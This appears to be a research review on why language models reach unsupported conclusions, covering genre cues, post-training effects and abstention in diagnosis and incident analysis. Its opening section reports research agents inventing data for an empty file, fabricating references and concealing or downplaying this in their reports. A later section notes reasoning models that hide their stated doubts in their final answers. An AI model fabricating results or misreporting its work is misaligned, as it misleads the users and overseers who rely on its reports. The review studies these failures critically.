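The rate of problems also depended heavily on the type of scenario. Problems occurred in 95 percent of runs when a task required a tool that the agent couldn't use, usually because the agent substituted something else, and in 81 percent when data was missing. There were none in the scenarios that tempted agents to tune a model on its test data or to report only favorable metrics. In some of these, an agent could succeed by doing the work properly, so not all 33 scenarios required it to admit failure. The overall rate of 34.2 percent is therefore specific to this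 mix of scenarios.

In one scenario, the task was to write a report on vibration in industrial machines, with comparisons between machines and a prioritized list of maintenance recommendations. The data file had nine column headings and no rows. The instructions included keeping conclusions in line with what the data supported.

In the run that Yang and colleagues describe, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 millimeters per second and a bearing temperature of 62.3 degrees Celsius, named four machines that did not appear in the file, compared the readings with an international standard and issued a maintenance schedule. It did not disclose that it had generated the data. This is an especially clear case of unwarranted closure, because Claude had no evidence for its conclusions. In one of three runs with the same prompt, however, Claude did disclose that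 it had generated the data.

### Completing the task and admitting how

Yang and colleagues then tested whether pressure in the prompt was responsible. The original prompt told agents never to stop because of missing data and never to ask for clarification, and it said the task was incomplete until the report existed. The team removed these instructions from the three scenarios with missing data and ran each of the seven models three times per scenario.

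| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invented data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent invented data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

The pressure affected whether agents admitted to inventing data, but had almost no effect on whether they invented it. The improvement in disclosure without pressure may be slightly smaller than it looks, because GLM-5 only partially disclosed the invention in three of those runs. Counting these as undisclosed would raise the undisclosed rate from 3.2 percent to 7.9 percent, which would still be a large drop from the rate under pressure.

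Disclosing a problem also doesn't make a conclusion warranted. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. If a maintenance schedule is based on invented readings, describing them as synthetic in a later paragraph doesn't make the schedule any better supported. The report would be easier to defend if the agent had presented all of it as a demonstration.

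The experiment therefore separates completing the report from concealing how it was completed. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining invention to an "intrinsic completion bias", which they say comes from training that rewards finishing and from language models' tendency to fill gaps, but they tested neither explanation. Both versions of the prompt appear to have required a comprehensive research report in an academic style, with methodology, results, discussion and mandatory figures. The tool instructions also described quitting as a project failure.

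If genre expectations lead agents to invent data, we would expect them to continue after the pressure is removed, because the document still needs a results section. We would expect the same if agents were obeying the user, who still wants results and figures, or if they had a general habit of filling gaps. Removing the pressure therefore does not distinguish these explanations. A better test would give all agents the same empty file and the same permission to stop, but ask some for a research report and others for a note on data quality.

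Genre expectations and obedience can't by themselves explain why models invent data. GPT-5.2 received the same prompts as the other models, but the detailed results show that it invented no data in its 18 runs. This contradicts the paper's statement that all seven models did so. Whether agents invented data also depended on how much real data they had. When the file contained one real week of electricity use and the task was an annual forecast, no agent invented data under pressure, and only Gemini did without pressure.

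### Pilot studies and fabrication

If the genre of a research paper encourages agents to invent results, they should invent fewer in a kind of paper that can end inconclusively. A pilot study, for example, is a small preliminary study that can acceptably conclude that a larger one is needed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found that the agent that often wrote pilot studies also fabricated least.

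Three coding agents each received 13 computer science topics, chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Each agent made three attempts per topic, for 117 papers. Two of the study's researchers then compared each paper with the agent's code and results, and checked its references.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that did not match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
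| Papers with fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers that propose a new method | 13% | 46% | 79% |
| Titles phrased as questions | 28% | 10% | 0% |
| Experiments planned per attempt | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Codex mostly wrote empirical studies, often with words like "pilot", "controlled" and "negative" in their titles. Kimi Code mostly proposed methods with names like "CAGER". Readers expect a paper that introduces a named method to show that the method works, but a paper with a question as its title can report that the answer is no. A genre account would therefore predict more fabrication in the method papers, and the differences are in that direction.

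But this is only suggestive, because the agents differ in many other ways. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments as Codex and spent less time on the project, so it had more gaps to fill. The models were also trained differently. And honesty may have led to the framing, rather than the reverse, since an agent that won't invent results and has only a few real ones may have to call its paper a pilot study.

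Codex also fabricated far fewer references, even though a pilot study needs real references as much as any other paper does. This suggests that Codex was more reliable in general, or at least that something other than the framing contributed to the difference.

Zhang and colleagues released the papers with their code and logs, so other researchers could compare method papers with empirical studies by the same agent. Claude Code would be the best candidate, because it wrote equal numbers of each and had mismatches in nearly a third of its work. If the mismatches were concentrated in its method papers, that would strengthen the genre account. An experiment that assigned the type of paper at random would be better still, because the agent couldn't choose a framing to suit its results.

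Codex framed its papers modestly, but Zhang and colleagues judged 41 percent of them to have too little experimental evidence, compared with 26 percent of Claude Code's. Part of the difference follows from their definition, under which a paper explicitly framed as a pilot study with limited evidence counts as underpowered.

### Answering from the sentence pattern

Models can also learn to associate cues smaller than a document type with a kind of answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb). They trained versions of OLMo 2 on facts in which each relation, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, always appeared in its own pattern. They then changed the words, the pattern or both.

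The version with 13 billion parameters gave the expected answer 94 percent of the time with the original wording. It still gave that answer 93 percent of the time when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" When they used the pattern from a different subject, accuracy with that pattern's original wording fell to 40 percent. The model evidently relied on the pattern even when the words no longer supported the answer.

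However, a familiar pattern was usually not enough to produce the expected answer when the question had lost all meaning. When the researchers filled the pattern with random words, the model gave the expected answer only 13 percent of the time, and the highest rate across the three sizes of tuned OLMo model was 24 percent. Correct answers to random words were therefore less common in OLMo than a reader might expect from Zewe's article on the research for MIT News. Zewe reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was nonsense, and gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model might answer "France".

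The training data also made the pattern unusually important. Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a vague statement that two things were associated, to avoid giving away the subject. The pattern, rather than the meaning of the words, therefore determined whether the model should complete a place with its country or its continent. Relying on the pattern was sensible for that data, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a cue but doesn't measure how heavily they rely on it when the wording is informative.

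Tests on models that had not received this training gave mixed results. When OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of social media posts, using a prompt pattern from another task lowered its accuracy from 85 to 48 percent, even though the prompt's meaning stayed roughly the same. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo's accuracy fell from 61 to 46 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 84 to 81 percent.

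A postmortem heading could work like one of these patterns and lead a model to name a cause that the logs don't adequately support. But Shaib and colleagues measured answers to short questions, where the expected answer was usually a known fact. When the logs don't establish a root cause, the correct response is to give none.

### Telling the model that a passage is fiction

Adding "this is fiction" to a passage changes its genre without changing its claims. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) used this phrase as one of ten instructions meant to make models answer from a false passage, such as one in which the BBC had developed macOS. The other instructions included role-play, a hypothetical framing and direct commands to use only the passage.

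The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they used only passages for which it had previously given the answer from its training instead of the passage's answer. The table shows how often the models then gave the passage's answer.

| Text added after the passage | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 29% | 6% | 6% |
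| Least effective instruction | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| Most effective instruction | 96% | 69% | 99% |

Even the least effective of the ten instructions changed at least 40 percent of the answers in every model, so "this is fiction", which was one of the ten, must have done so too. The framing of a passage can evidently have a large effect on whether a model accepts what the passage states. The effect also varied between models. The instruction to answer "based on the context" ranked fifth for Llama and last for Gemma.

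The fiction label could work by making the model expect a different kind of text, or just by removing the conflict between the passage and reality. Only the first would resemble a genre prior. If macOS belongs to the BBC in a story, "the BBC" is the correct answer to a question about that story, so a model that gives this answer has applied the label correctly and has not drawn an unwarranted conclusion.

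The answer format also mattered. For a passage that placed Paris in Asia, Mistral answered "Asia" when the fiction label came with a request for a single word. Without that request, it answered that Paris was in Europe. Ho and colleagues observe that in a similar case, where they told the model to ignore what it knew, it used the extra space to object. This result comes from a single passage, but it resembles Usman's finding that required fields can keep a model from expressing doubts it would raise in prose.

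### When a topic overrides the document

Sometimes a few words about a topic seem to shift a text into another genre. In April 2026, US prosecutors filed a memorandum to keep a defendant in custody before trial. It describes the defendant's train journey to Chicago as "a route famous for its scenic views", then mentions mountains, deserts and the Great Plains. This description would suit a travel brochure but does not support the case for detention.

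A *New York Times* article about rising food prices, published the following month, similarly describes tomatoes as "tart bursts of flavor in salads and sandwiches". Such passages are known as genre glitches. One explanation is that a language model associates trains with travel marketing and tomatoes with recipes. In the formula for inferring a genre, the word "tomatoes" would briefly increase the weight given to food writing, even though the rest of the article is about inflation.

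Neither example is good evidence about language models. The journalist confirmed that she did not use AI to write the article, and the memorandum's style alone can't establish that a model wrote any of it. People also add irrelevant color to their writing. If models do produce such glitches, though, nearby words can affect what a model writes next more than the document type does.

Endings may be less vulnerable to this kind of interruption. A conclusion in a postmortem usually comes directly after a heading such as "Root cause", so the nearest words and the rest of the document both favor naming a cause. To find out which matters more, researchers could put "Root cause" above the last paragraph of an open ticket, remove it from a postmortem, and see whether the model's conclusion follows the heading or the rest of the document.

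## Do base models conclude as readily as tuned ones?

Changing the document can show whether genre affects a conclusion, but not at which stage of training the effect arose. Researchers can find that out by comparing a base model with tuned versions of it. All of these models learned from the same pretraining documents, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how researchers prompt them.

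If models learn the habit of drawing conclusions in pretraining, a base model should already draw them at about the rate found in its training documents. In the invented company archive, 55 percent of the postmortems on incidents with a gap in the logs name a cause. A base model trained on that archive should name a cause about as often, and so should its tuned versions. If post-training creates or amplifies the habit, the rate should rise with each stage. Post-training can also teach models to abstain, which would lower the rate.

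Training on people's preferences could amplify a habit a great deal. In the usual mathematical description, developers train a model toward a higher reward r but penalize it for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result is

p(ending, tuned) ∝ p(ending, start) × exp(r(ending) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 40 percent of a model's stories end neatly, a neat ending earns 0.2 more reward than an open one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a neat ending by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share from 40 to 83 percent. A mild preference among raters could therefore explain why models' stories end more neatly than human ones.

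The genre effect is a difference between types of document, such as postmortems and open tickets, so a genre prior could exist even if tuning makes a model name causes more often overall. If tuning raises the rate by a similar amount in both types, it has added a general tendency to name causes, but if it widens the gap between them, it has strengthened the genre prior.

### Four versions of one model

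*Narrative Flattening* compares the base version of OLMo 32B with versions saved after each of three post-training stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

The researchers cut human-written stories after 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of their sentences and had each version write the rest, five times per cut. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar.

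To measure how evenly the theme develops, they converted each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated its distance from the sentence before. Their score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their average. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5, from a text that stays on one subject and then jumps to another, give a score of 0.87. Four distances of 2 give a score of zero.

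| Stories | Human | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| StoryStar | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's score is 8.0 percent below the human level. The gap grows to 15.1 percent after fine-tuning and 22.2 percent after preference training, and reinforcement learning doesn't widen it further. For the two amateur collections, the base model is at about the human level and the score falls only during post-training. This pattern is expected if a base model imitates human documents and post-training then changes its behavior. Fine-tuning alone accounts for the whole drop on Tell Me a Story.

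The researchers also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The tuned version scored lower in all nine combinations of model and collection, but the difference was sometimes tiny. For Gemma and *The New Yorker*, the score fell only from 0.096 to 0.095.

### An instruction to conclude

The tuned versions of OLMo received a chat message telling them to "continue this story to its conclusion" in about a given number of words, while the base model received only the story so far. Any difference between the base and tuned versions could therefore come from the training or the prompt. This would be a serious problem in a study of endings, because only the tuned versions were asked to write one.

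To check the effect of the prompt, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction as plain text before the story. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, the base model's score rose from 0.093 to 0.100, close to the human 0.101, while the final version scored 0.079. Scores for the other two collections hardly changed. The instruction therefore does not explain why the tuned models' themes develop more evenly.

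The instruction explains much of the change in style. It reduced the variation in style between stories in the base model's *New Yorker* continuations from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level, compared with 0.37 for the final version. This check is imperfect because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. Comparisons among the three tuned versions are safer, since all of them received the same prompt.

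The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence (about 500 words in 12 sentences), compared with 16 for the human authors. The researchers sampled at a high temperature of 1.2, so some of this output was probably not ordinary prose. That could distort every measurement at the base stage.

### Even stories and closed stories

The study measures theme, emotion and style, but not whether a story resolves. A story can develop at a steady pace and still end without a resolution, for example by stopping when the lovers hear the wolves howl.

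The emotional measurements are slightly more relevant to closure. In the human *New Yorker* continuations, 20 percent of sentences expressed conflict, such as anger or disapproval, compared with 47 percent for the base model and 8 percent for the final version. Neutral sentences made up 29 percent of the human continuations, 13 percent of the base model's and 45 percent of the final version's. A story with little conflict may leave less to resolve, but it can also end calmly with its questions unanswered.

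The differences between collections are more informative about genre, because a model with a genre prior must respond differently to different kinds of text. In the human stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity together account for 41 percent of sentences in *The New Yorker* and 23 percent on StoryStar. This gap is wider for the base model, at 79 and 33 percent, and almost disappears in the final version, at 21 and 17 percent.

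If endings followed the same pattern, base models would have stronger genre priors, and tuned models would conclude at a similar rate whatever the document. But all three collections contain short fiction, so a tuned model that treats them alike may still distinguish a postmortem from an open ticket.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Tuned models' repetition of certain words in stories is a more extreme example of a habit that goes far beyond the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four tuned models (a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) for 5,000 stories each, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words: "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and seven occupations, including keeper and clockmaker. "Lighthouse" alone appeared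 in 51 percent.

The name "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction among OLMo 3's pretraining documents. The models therefore did not get this frequency from pretraining text. The name is more common in the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, at 53 times per million words, but still far less common than in the models' stories.

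Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain why the 11 words dominate. The share of stories containing any of them is 3.0 percent in OLMo's fine-tuning data, 8.0 percent among the preferred answers in its preference data and 10.9 percent in its reinforcement learning data, but the fine-tuning data has far more of these stories (2,092) than the preference data (548). Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and so toward safe, generic ones.

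They did not test a base model or follow one model through the stages, so the evidence against pretraining comes from word counts. Still, about 4 percent of OLMo's post-training stories contain one of the words, and a model that copied its data in proportion would use them about that often. Post-training could similarly make neat endings more common, but the word counts don't show that it does, because a story about a lighthouse keeper can end in any way.

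### Style and similarity

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared base and tuned models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of British texts in many genres, including press articles, academic writing and fiction, and measured how much the continuations differed from what the human authors wrote next. Their measure combines 67 grammatical features into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how much it resembles conversation.

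The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched the human texts best. Its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. As in the OLMo study, only the tuned models received an instruction. They were asked to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words and told that the text didn't have to be factually correct.

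The effect of tuning also seemed to depend on genre. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's text-continuation and chat modes and found the largest shifts on the first two dimensions in fiction, while press and academic texts changed little. This is only suggestive, because the text-continuation mode had also been trained with human feedback. If the same pattern held for endings, base and tuned models would differ more in stories than in research papers.

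These results seem to conflict with the conclusion in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, based on only four pairs of models, that post-training is not responsible for models' style. But neither comparison examined how texts end, and a base model can match an author's grammar while still giving an article a conclusion the author would have rejected.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* adds some evidence on preference training. The researchers compared stories written from 44 Reddit prompts, judging which of two candidates was closer in plot and themes to a reference story. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, their automatic method chose it 31 percent of the time for human writers and 80 to 90 percent of the time for most of the open and closed models. The lowest figure for any model was 63 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo that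 had been fine-tuned but not yet preference-trained.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made the fine-tuned OLMo repeat itself much less, and its score on a second automatic measure fell from 99 to 77 percent. The later versions, which had also gone through preference training, hardly changed. This suggests that preference training makes it harder to move a model away from its usual story, though fine-tuning had already made the stories more alike than human ones.

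The researchers left out the base model because its stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit. A study of closure would face the same difficulty. A base model that drifts off topic or runs out of space leaves its story unresolved, but this doesn't mean it predicted an open ending.

### When a guess beats abstention

Kalai and colleagues offer the rival explanation that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Of the ten popular tests they surveyed, only one could give any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it might still score such an answer below a flawed attempt.

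Suppose a test awards one point for naming the cause of the payment outage, and the model gives a 20 percent chance to an exhausted connection pool and less to every other cause. If p is the chance of being right and k is the number of points lost for an error, the expected score for a guess is

p − (1 − p) × k

An abstention scores zero whatever the penalty.

| Penalty for an error | Expected score for a 20 percent guess | Better choice |
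|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Guess |
| 0.25 points | 0 | Equal |
| 1 point | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 points | −7.00 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues propose including a stated confidence threshold t in tests and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than t. At a threshold of 50 percent, the penalty is one point, so a model should abstain if its guess has a 20 percent chance of being right.

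Where there is a right answer, as with root causes, diagnoses and exam questions, this explanation predicts more guessing after post-training. It can't easily explain neat endings in fiction, because no program can mark the ending of a story right or wrong. In the OLMo study, the stage that rewards checkable answers had no further effect on how evenly the stories developed. Preference training is a more likely cause of changes in fiction.

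The incentive account is also consistent with base models inventing facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining itself leads to errors on arbitrary facts, even if every training document is accurate. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to invent answers for at least 20 percent of birthdays.

### Are base models better calibrated?

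Kalai and colleagues argue that base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that when they give an answer a 70 percent chance of being right, it is right about 70 percent of the time. Their main example is GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward.

A base model calibrated to the company's archive of postmortems can still name a cause too often across all the company's incidents, because the archive contains only the incidents people wrote up. Restoring the calibration lost in post-training would therefore not remove this bias.

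### Abstention before and after post-training

*AbstentionBench* measures how often, at each stage of training, the Tülu 3 models abstain when they should on questions with unknown answers, false premises and other problems. The models start from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and go through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning and preference training, so post-training doesn't simply make models more willing to answer. Abstention then got worse after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as the incentive account predicts. The pattern was similar in a 70-billion-parameter model.

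The main exception was questions whose context leaves out a key detail. These most resemble a request to explain the payment outage from bare logs. In one example, a vet has prescribed a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. Post-training made models worse at abstaining on these questions, with a sharp drop during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such examples.

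This is the most direct evidence here that post-training can increase unwarranted conclusions. It also means the increase began before reinforcement learning, so rewards for correct answers can't fully explain it. The example answers could have taught the model that a question with some context always has an answer. A smaller concern is that a base model may ramble without answering, and the judge, another language model, could have counted some of those responses as abstentions, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

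Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of thought before it answers, had a clearer effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the tuned models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most with answerable questions. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information.

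Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 up to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but did not help it abstain, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. The model often expressed uncertainty in its chain of thought, which was a reason to abstain, but then answered without mentioning it.

These models are old, but frontier models from 2025 and 2026 still chose an option for most of the medical exam questions from which Handler and colleagues had removed the correct answer. That test included no base models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

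### Confidence, decisions and distributions

A model may name an unsupported cause because it is too confident, or because it answers despite its doubts. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two of four kinds of miscalibration. The examples in the table apply this scheme to the payment outage, using invented numbers.

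| Kind of miscalibration | Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim does not match how often such claims are true | The model gives the exhausted pool a 90 percent chance, but such diagnoses are right 20 percent of the time |
| Metacognitive | The model misjudges its own ability or whether it should answer | The model gives the pool a 20 percent chance and still names it as the root cause |
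| Distributional | Outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers | The model blames the pool in 95 of 100 drafts, although the logs fit many causes |
| Probabilistic | Outputs do not match the probabilities stated in the prompt | An engineer asks for random test incidents, half of them caused by the pool, and the model uses the pool in nearly all |

Hu and colleagues give the example of premature closure in medicine, where a model may have little confidence in a diagnosis but give one anyway because its training favors responding. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* appear to have had this problem when doubt appeared in their chains of thought but not in their answers. Making such a model's confidence more accurate would help little unless it also changed the decision to answer.

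A genre prior, such as one triggered by a postmortem template, might make the model more confident that the pool ran out, or it might make the model more likely to name a cause without changing its confidence. Researchers could distinguish these effects by separately asking the model for the probability that the pool ran out, once with the template and once with an open ticket. If the probability is 20 percent both times but the model names the pool only in the postmortem, genre has affected only the decision to name a cause.

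Only part of the scheme applies to fiction. A story can't show whether a model is overconfident about a fact, but a model that nearly always writes neat endings misses too many kinds of good stories.

Hu and colleagues present the scheme as a way to diagnose failures, not to explain their causes. The same mismatch could come from pretraining, preference training or the wording of a prompt. They do argue that post-training often damages calibration, but developers publish little that would let outsiders check this for current models. Hu and colleagues surveyed technical reports for major models released after GPT-4 and found none that measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

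### Null results and unsolved cases

None of these comparisons has the base and tuned versions of one model write up the same null result or unsolved outage. The questions with missing context in *AbstentionBench* come closest, but they ask for an answer rather than the end of a document. The fiction studies have models continue documents, but they measure theme, emotion, style, vocabulary or similarity instead of closure.

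OLMo would be a good model for comparing base and tuned versions because its developers have released its training data and the versions saved between training stages. Researchers could give each version the same unfinished postmortem, without chat formatting or an instruction to conclude. They could also count how many postmortems in the pretraining data name a cause after logs that contain similarly little evidence. If the base model named causes much more often than those documents do, that would count against the pretraining explanation.

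## Which changes make models leave a question open?

Developers and users can try to prevent unsupported conclusions by changing when a model may answer, what the document asks for, which evidence the document includes, or what the model trains on. A change that works is only a limited clue to why the model concluded too readily, because it can work without removing the cause. For example, a second model that checks every diagnosis might catch unsupported ones, whatever produced them.

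### Delaying the diagnosis

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 diagnostic tests from published case reports. Each test lists ten possible diagnoses and reveals the patient's findings one at a time. After each finding, a model can wait for the next one or submit a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three other models marked the first point at which the findings rule out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. The average case has about 26 findings and reaches this point after 21.

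The nine tested models submitted a diagnosis before that point in 16 to 99 percent of cases. Qwen3-8B did so most often, and only 10 percent of its early diagnoses were correct, about the same as guessing at random among ten options.

To check whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, the researchers returned to the cases each model had answered too early and wrongly. They showed the model just enough of the findings to support a diagnosis and measured the probability it gave each one. The correct diagnosis had the highest probability in 49.2 to 78.4 percent of these cases, depending on the model.

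In an experiment called Natural Gate, Feng and colleagues then made the models wait. Whenever a model tried to submit a diagnosis too early, the software left the diagnosis out of the conversation and revealed the next finding. Once the findings were sufficient, the model could answer or keep waiting. The table shows the results for six of the nine models, counting only cases they had originally answered early.

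| Model | Cases answered early | Correct originally | Correct with the gate | Correct diagnoses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.4% |

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points across all nine models. Some improvement is unsurprising, since more evidence usually helps. But the gate added no medical knowledge, so many of the errors must have come from the decision to stop. A model can evidently get this decision wrong even when it would have reasoned correctly from the full evidence.

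The gate requires someone to know in advance when the evidence will be sufficient, so it is not a practical remedy. It also doesn't show why the models answered early. The prompt told them to wait until the findings ruled out the other diagnoses, so obedience doesn't obviously explain it. A genre prior learned from complete case reports may be part of the explanation. However, when the researchers turned on written reasoning in seven of the models, the rate of early answers rose to at least 94 percent in each. The cases and their format were the same, so genre alone cannot explain that increase.

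Feng and colleagues also built a system that doesn't depend on knowing the right moment to diagnose. The model proposes a diagnosis, reviews it in a separate context and quotes the findings that support it. It can also consult notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. A program checks the quotations word for word, and if the diagnosis fails the review, the model has to wait for more findings. Accuracy rose by between 12.0 and 51.1 points across five models. In a smaller test, removing the review lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points and removing the notes lowered it by 9 to 14.5. Much of the improvement therefore came from the knowledge in the notes.

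The system's effect on early answers is less clear. Kimi K2.6's rate of early answers fell from 50 to 20 percent in this comparison, but it was only 17 percent in the main experiment. A separate step also helped in fiction, where models wrote less predictable stories when they planned the scenes first.

### An ending for unknown causes

A program can name unsupported causes without using a language model. Microsoft's Azure cloud used to trace network failures with a program that added up weighted warning signs and named the part of the network with the highest total as the cause. Some parts of a large network always show minor faults, so the program named one of them even when the network was not responsible. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) reports that the program's false positive rate was 18 to 22 percent. The program had never learned from postmortems, but it always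 named a cause because its procedure had no way to finish without one.

Its replacement, CoreSec, also follows fixed rules, but it abstains when evidence is missing or contradictory and shows engineers which data were missing. False positives fell below 1 percent, probably in part because of the new rules for combining evidence. Gaikwad and Pandey also scored CoreSec against postmortems whose authors could see its verdict, which may have made it look more accurate than it was.

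Some incidents never receive a definitive root cause (*Diviner*, 2026), so an incident report needs a normal way to record that. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model four possible endings: resolved, provisionally resolved, more evidence needed, and stalled. The system records competing explanations, the evidence for and against each, and the checks that might distinguish between them.

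On 66 real data center incidents, a judge model scored the full system's diagnoses at 57.7 on average, compared with 51.0 for a version without this record. The full system completed 62 cases and the simpler version 65. In one incident, the simpler version diagnosed an overloaded disk. The full system favored a flood of connections as the cause, but marked the case as stalled and proposed a check to settle the question.

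Leaving cases open cannot explain the whole improvement. The full system left only four of the 66 cases incomplete. Even if its score on each had risen from 0 to 100, the average would have increased by only 4/66 × 100 = 6.1 points, less than the actual 6.7. The record must therefore have improved some completed diagnoses too. The study also doesn't establish which incidents couldn't be decided from the available evidence, so it can't show whether the system left the right ones open.

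Another approach is to ask for evidence against a conclusion. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that investigate software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For every proposed cause, an agent must list evidence against it or state that it found none, and there is a field for open questions.

The agents' three best hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent, at about 8.5 times the cost. The two systems differed in many ways, and the researchers did not test the counterevidence field separately. The best evidence for the field is one incident in which a truck unloaded at an unsafe angle. An agent trying to disprove the incident ticket's theory found the real defect, a safety check that briefly reported a safe angle after every restart.

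Another of these agents looks for recent code changes that might have caused the failure, and is told to abstain unless it finds evidence of one. It abstained in 11 of the 12 incidents. This suggests that a model will leave a question open when that is the expected outcome of its task, although the study doesn't report how often a recent change was responsible. The agents as a group always proposed causes, and every test incident had a known cause.

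Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to a form is often not enough to make models use it. Most of the open models that Usman tested ignored the option. Usman also ran five of them with software that forced their output to fit the form but still allowed this answer. In about 200 trials, they never chose it for the public's mood, the themes of the replies or a typical reaction. They chose it 12 times for how controversial the post was, so they were able to produce it. Similarly, research agents invented data almost as often after researchers removed the pressure to finish and allowed them to stop.

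The type of field can also matter. GPT-5.5 was given a form that required an answer about the phone call that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to choose from a fixed list. The quotation field accepted any text, and there it wrote that no quotation was available. A blank space under "Root cause" may therefore be safer than a menu of causes, unless the menu includes "unknown". Usman expects the same pattern in incident reports but did not test them.

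### Showing the model what is normal

A model may also name the wrong cause because routine events in its input look like evidence. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined software that selects unusual signals from a bank's computer systems for a model to diagnose. One memory signal crossed the alarm threshold in 97 percent of fault-free ten-minute periods because the system regularly cleared unused memory. Another crossed it in only 17 periods over ten days, 13 of them during incidents. The model received both signals in the same format, with nothing to show that one was routine.

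The remedy is a fault-free profile, which states how often each signal crosses the threshold when nothing is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a signal multiplies the odds of a fault by

P(signal | fault) / P(signal | no fault)

The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a signal that appears in 97 percent of normal periods can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.97, or 1.03, which is almost no evidence. For a signal that appears in 0.39 percent of normal periods, the limit is about 256. Without the profile, a model has to guess which kind of signal it has.

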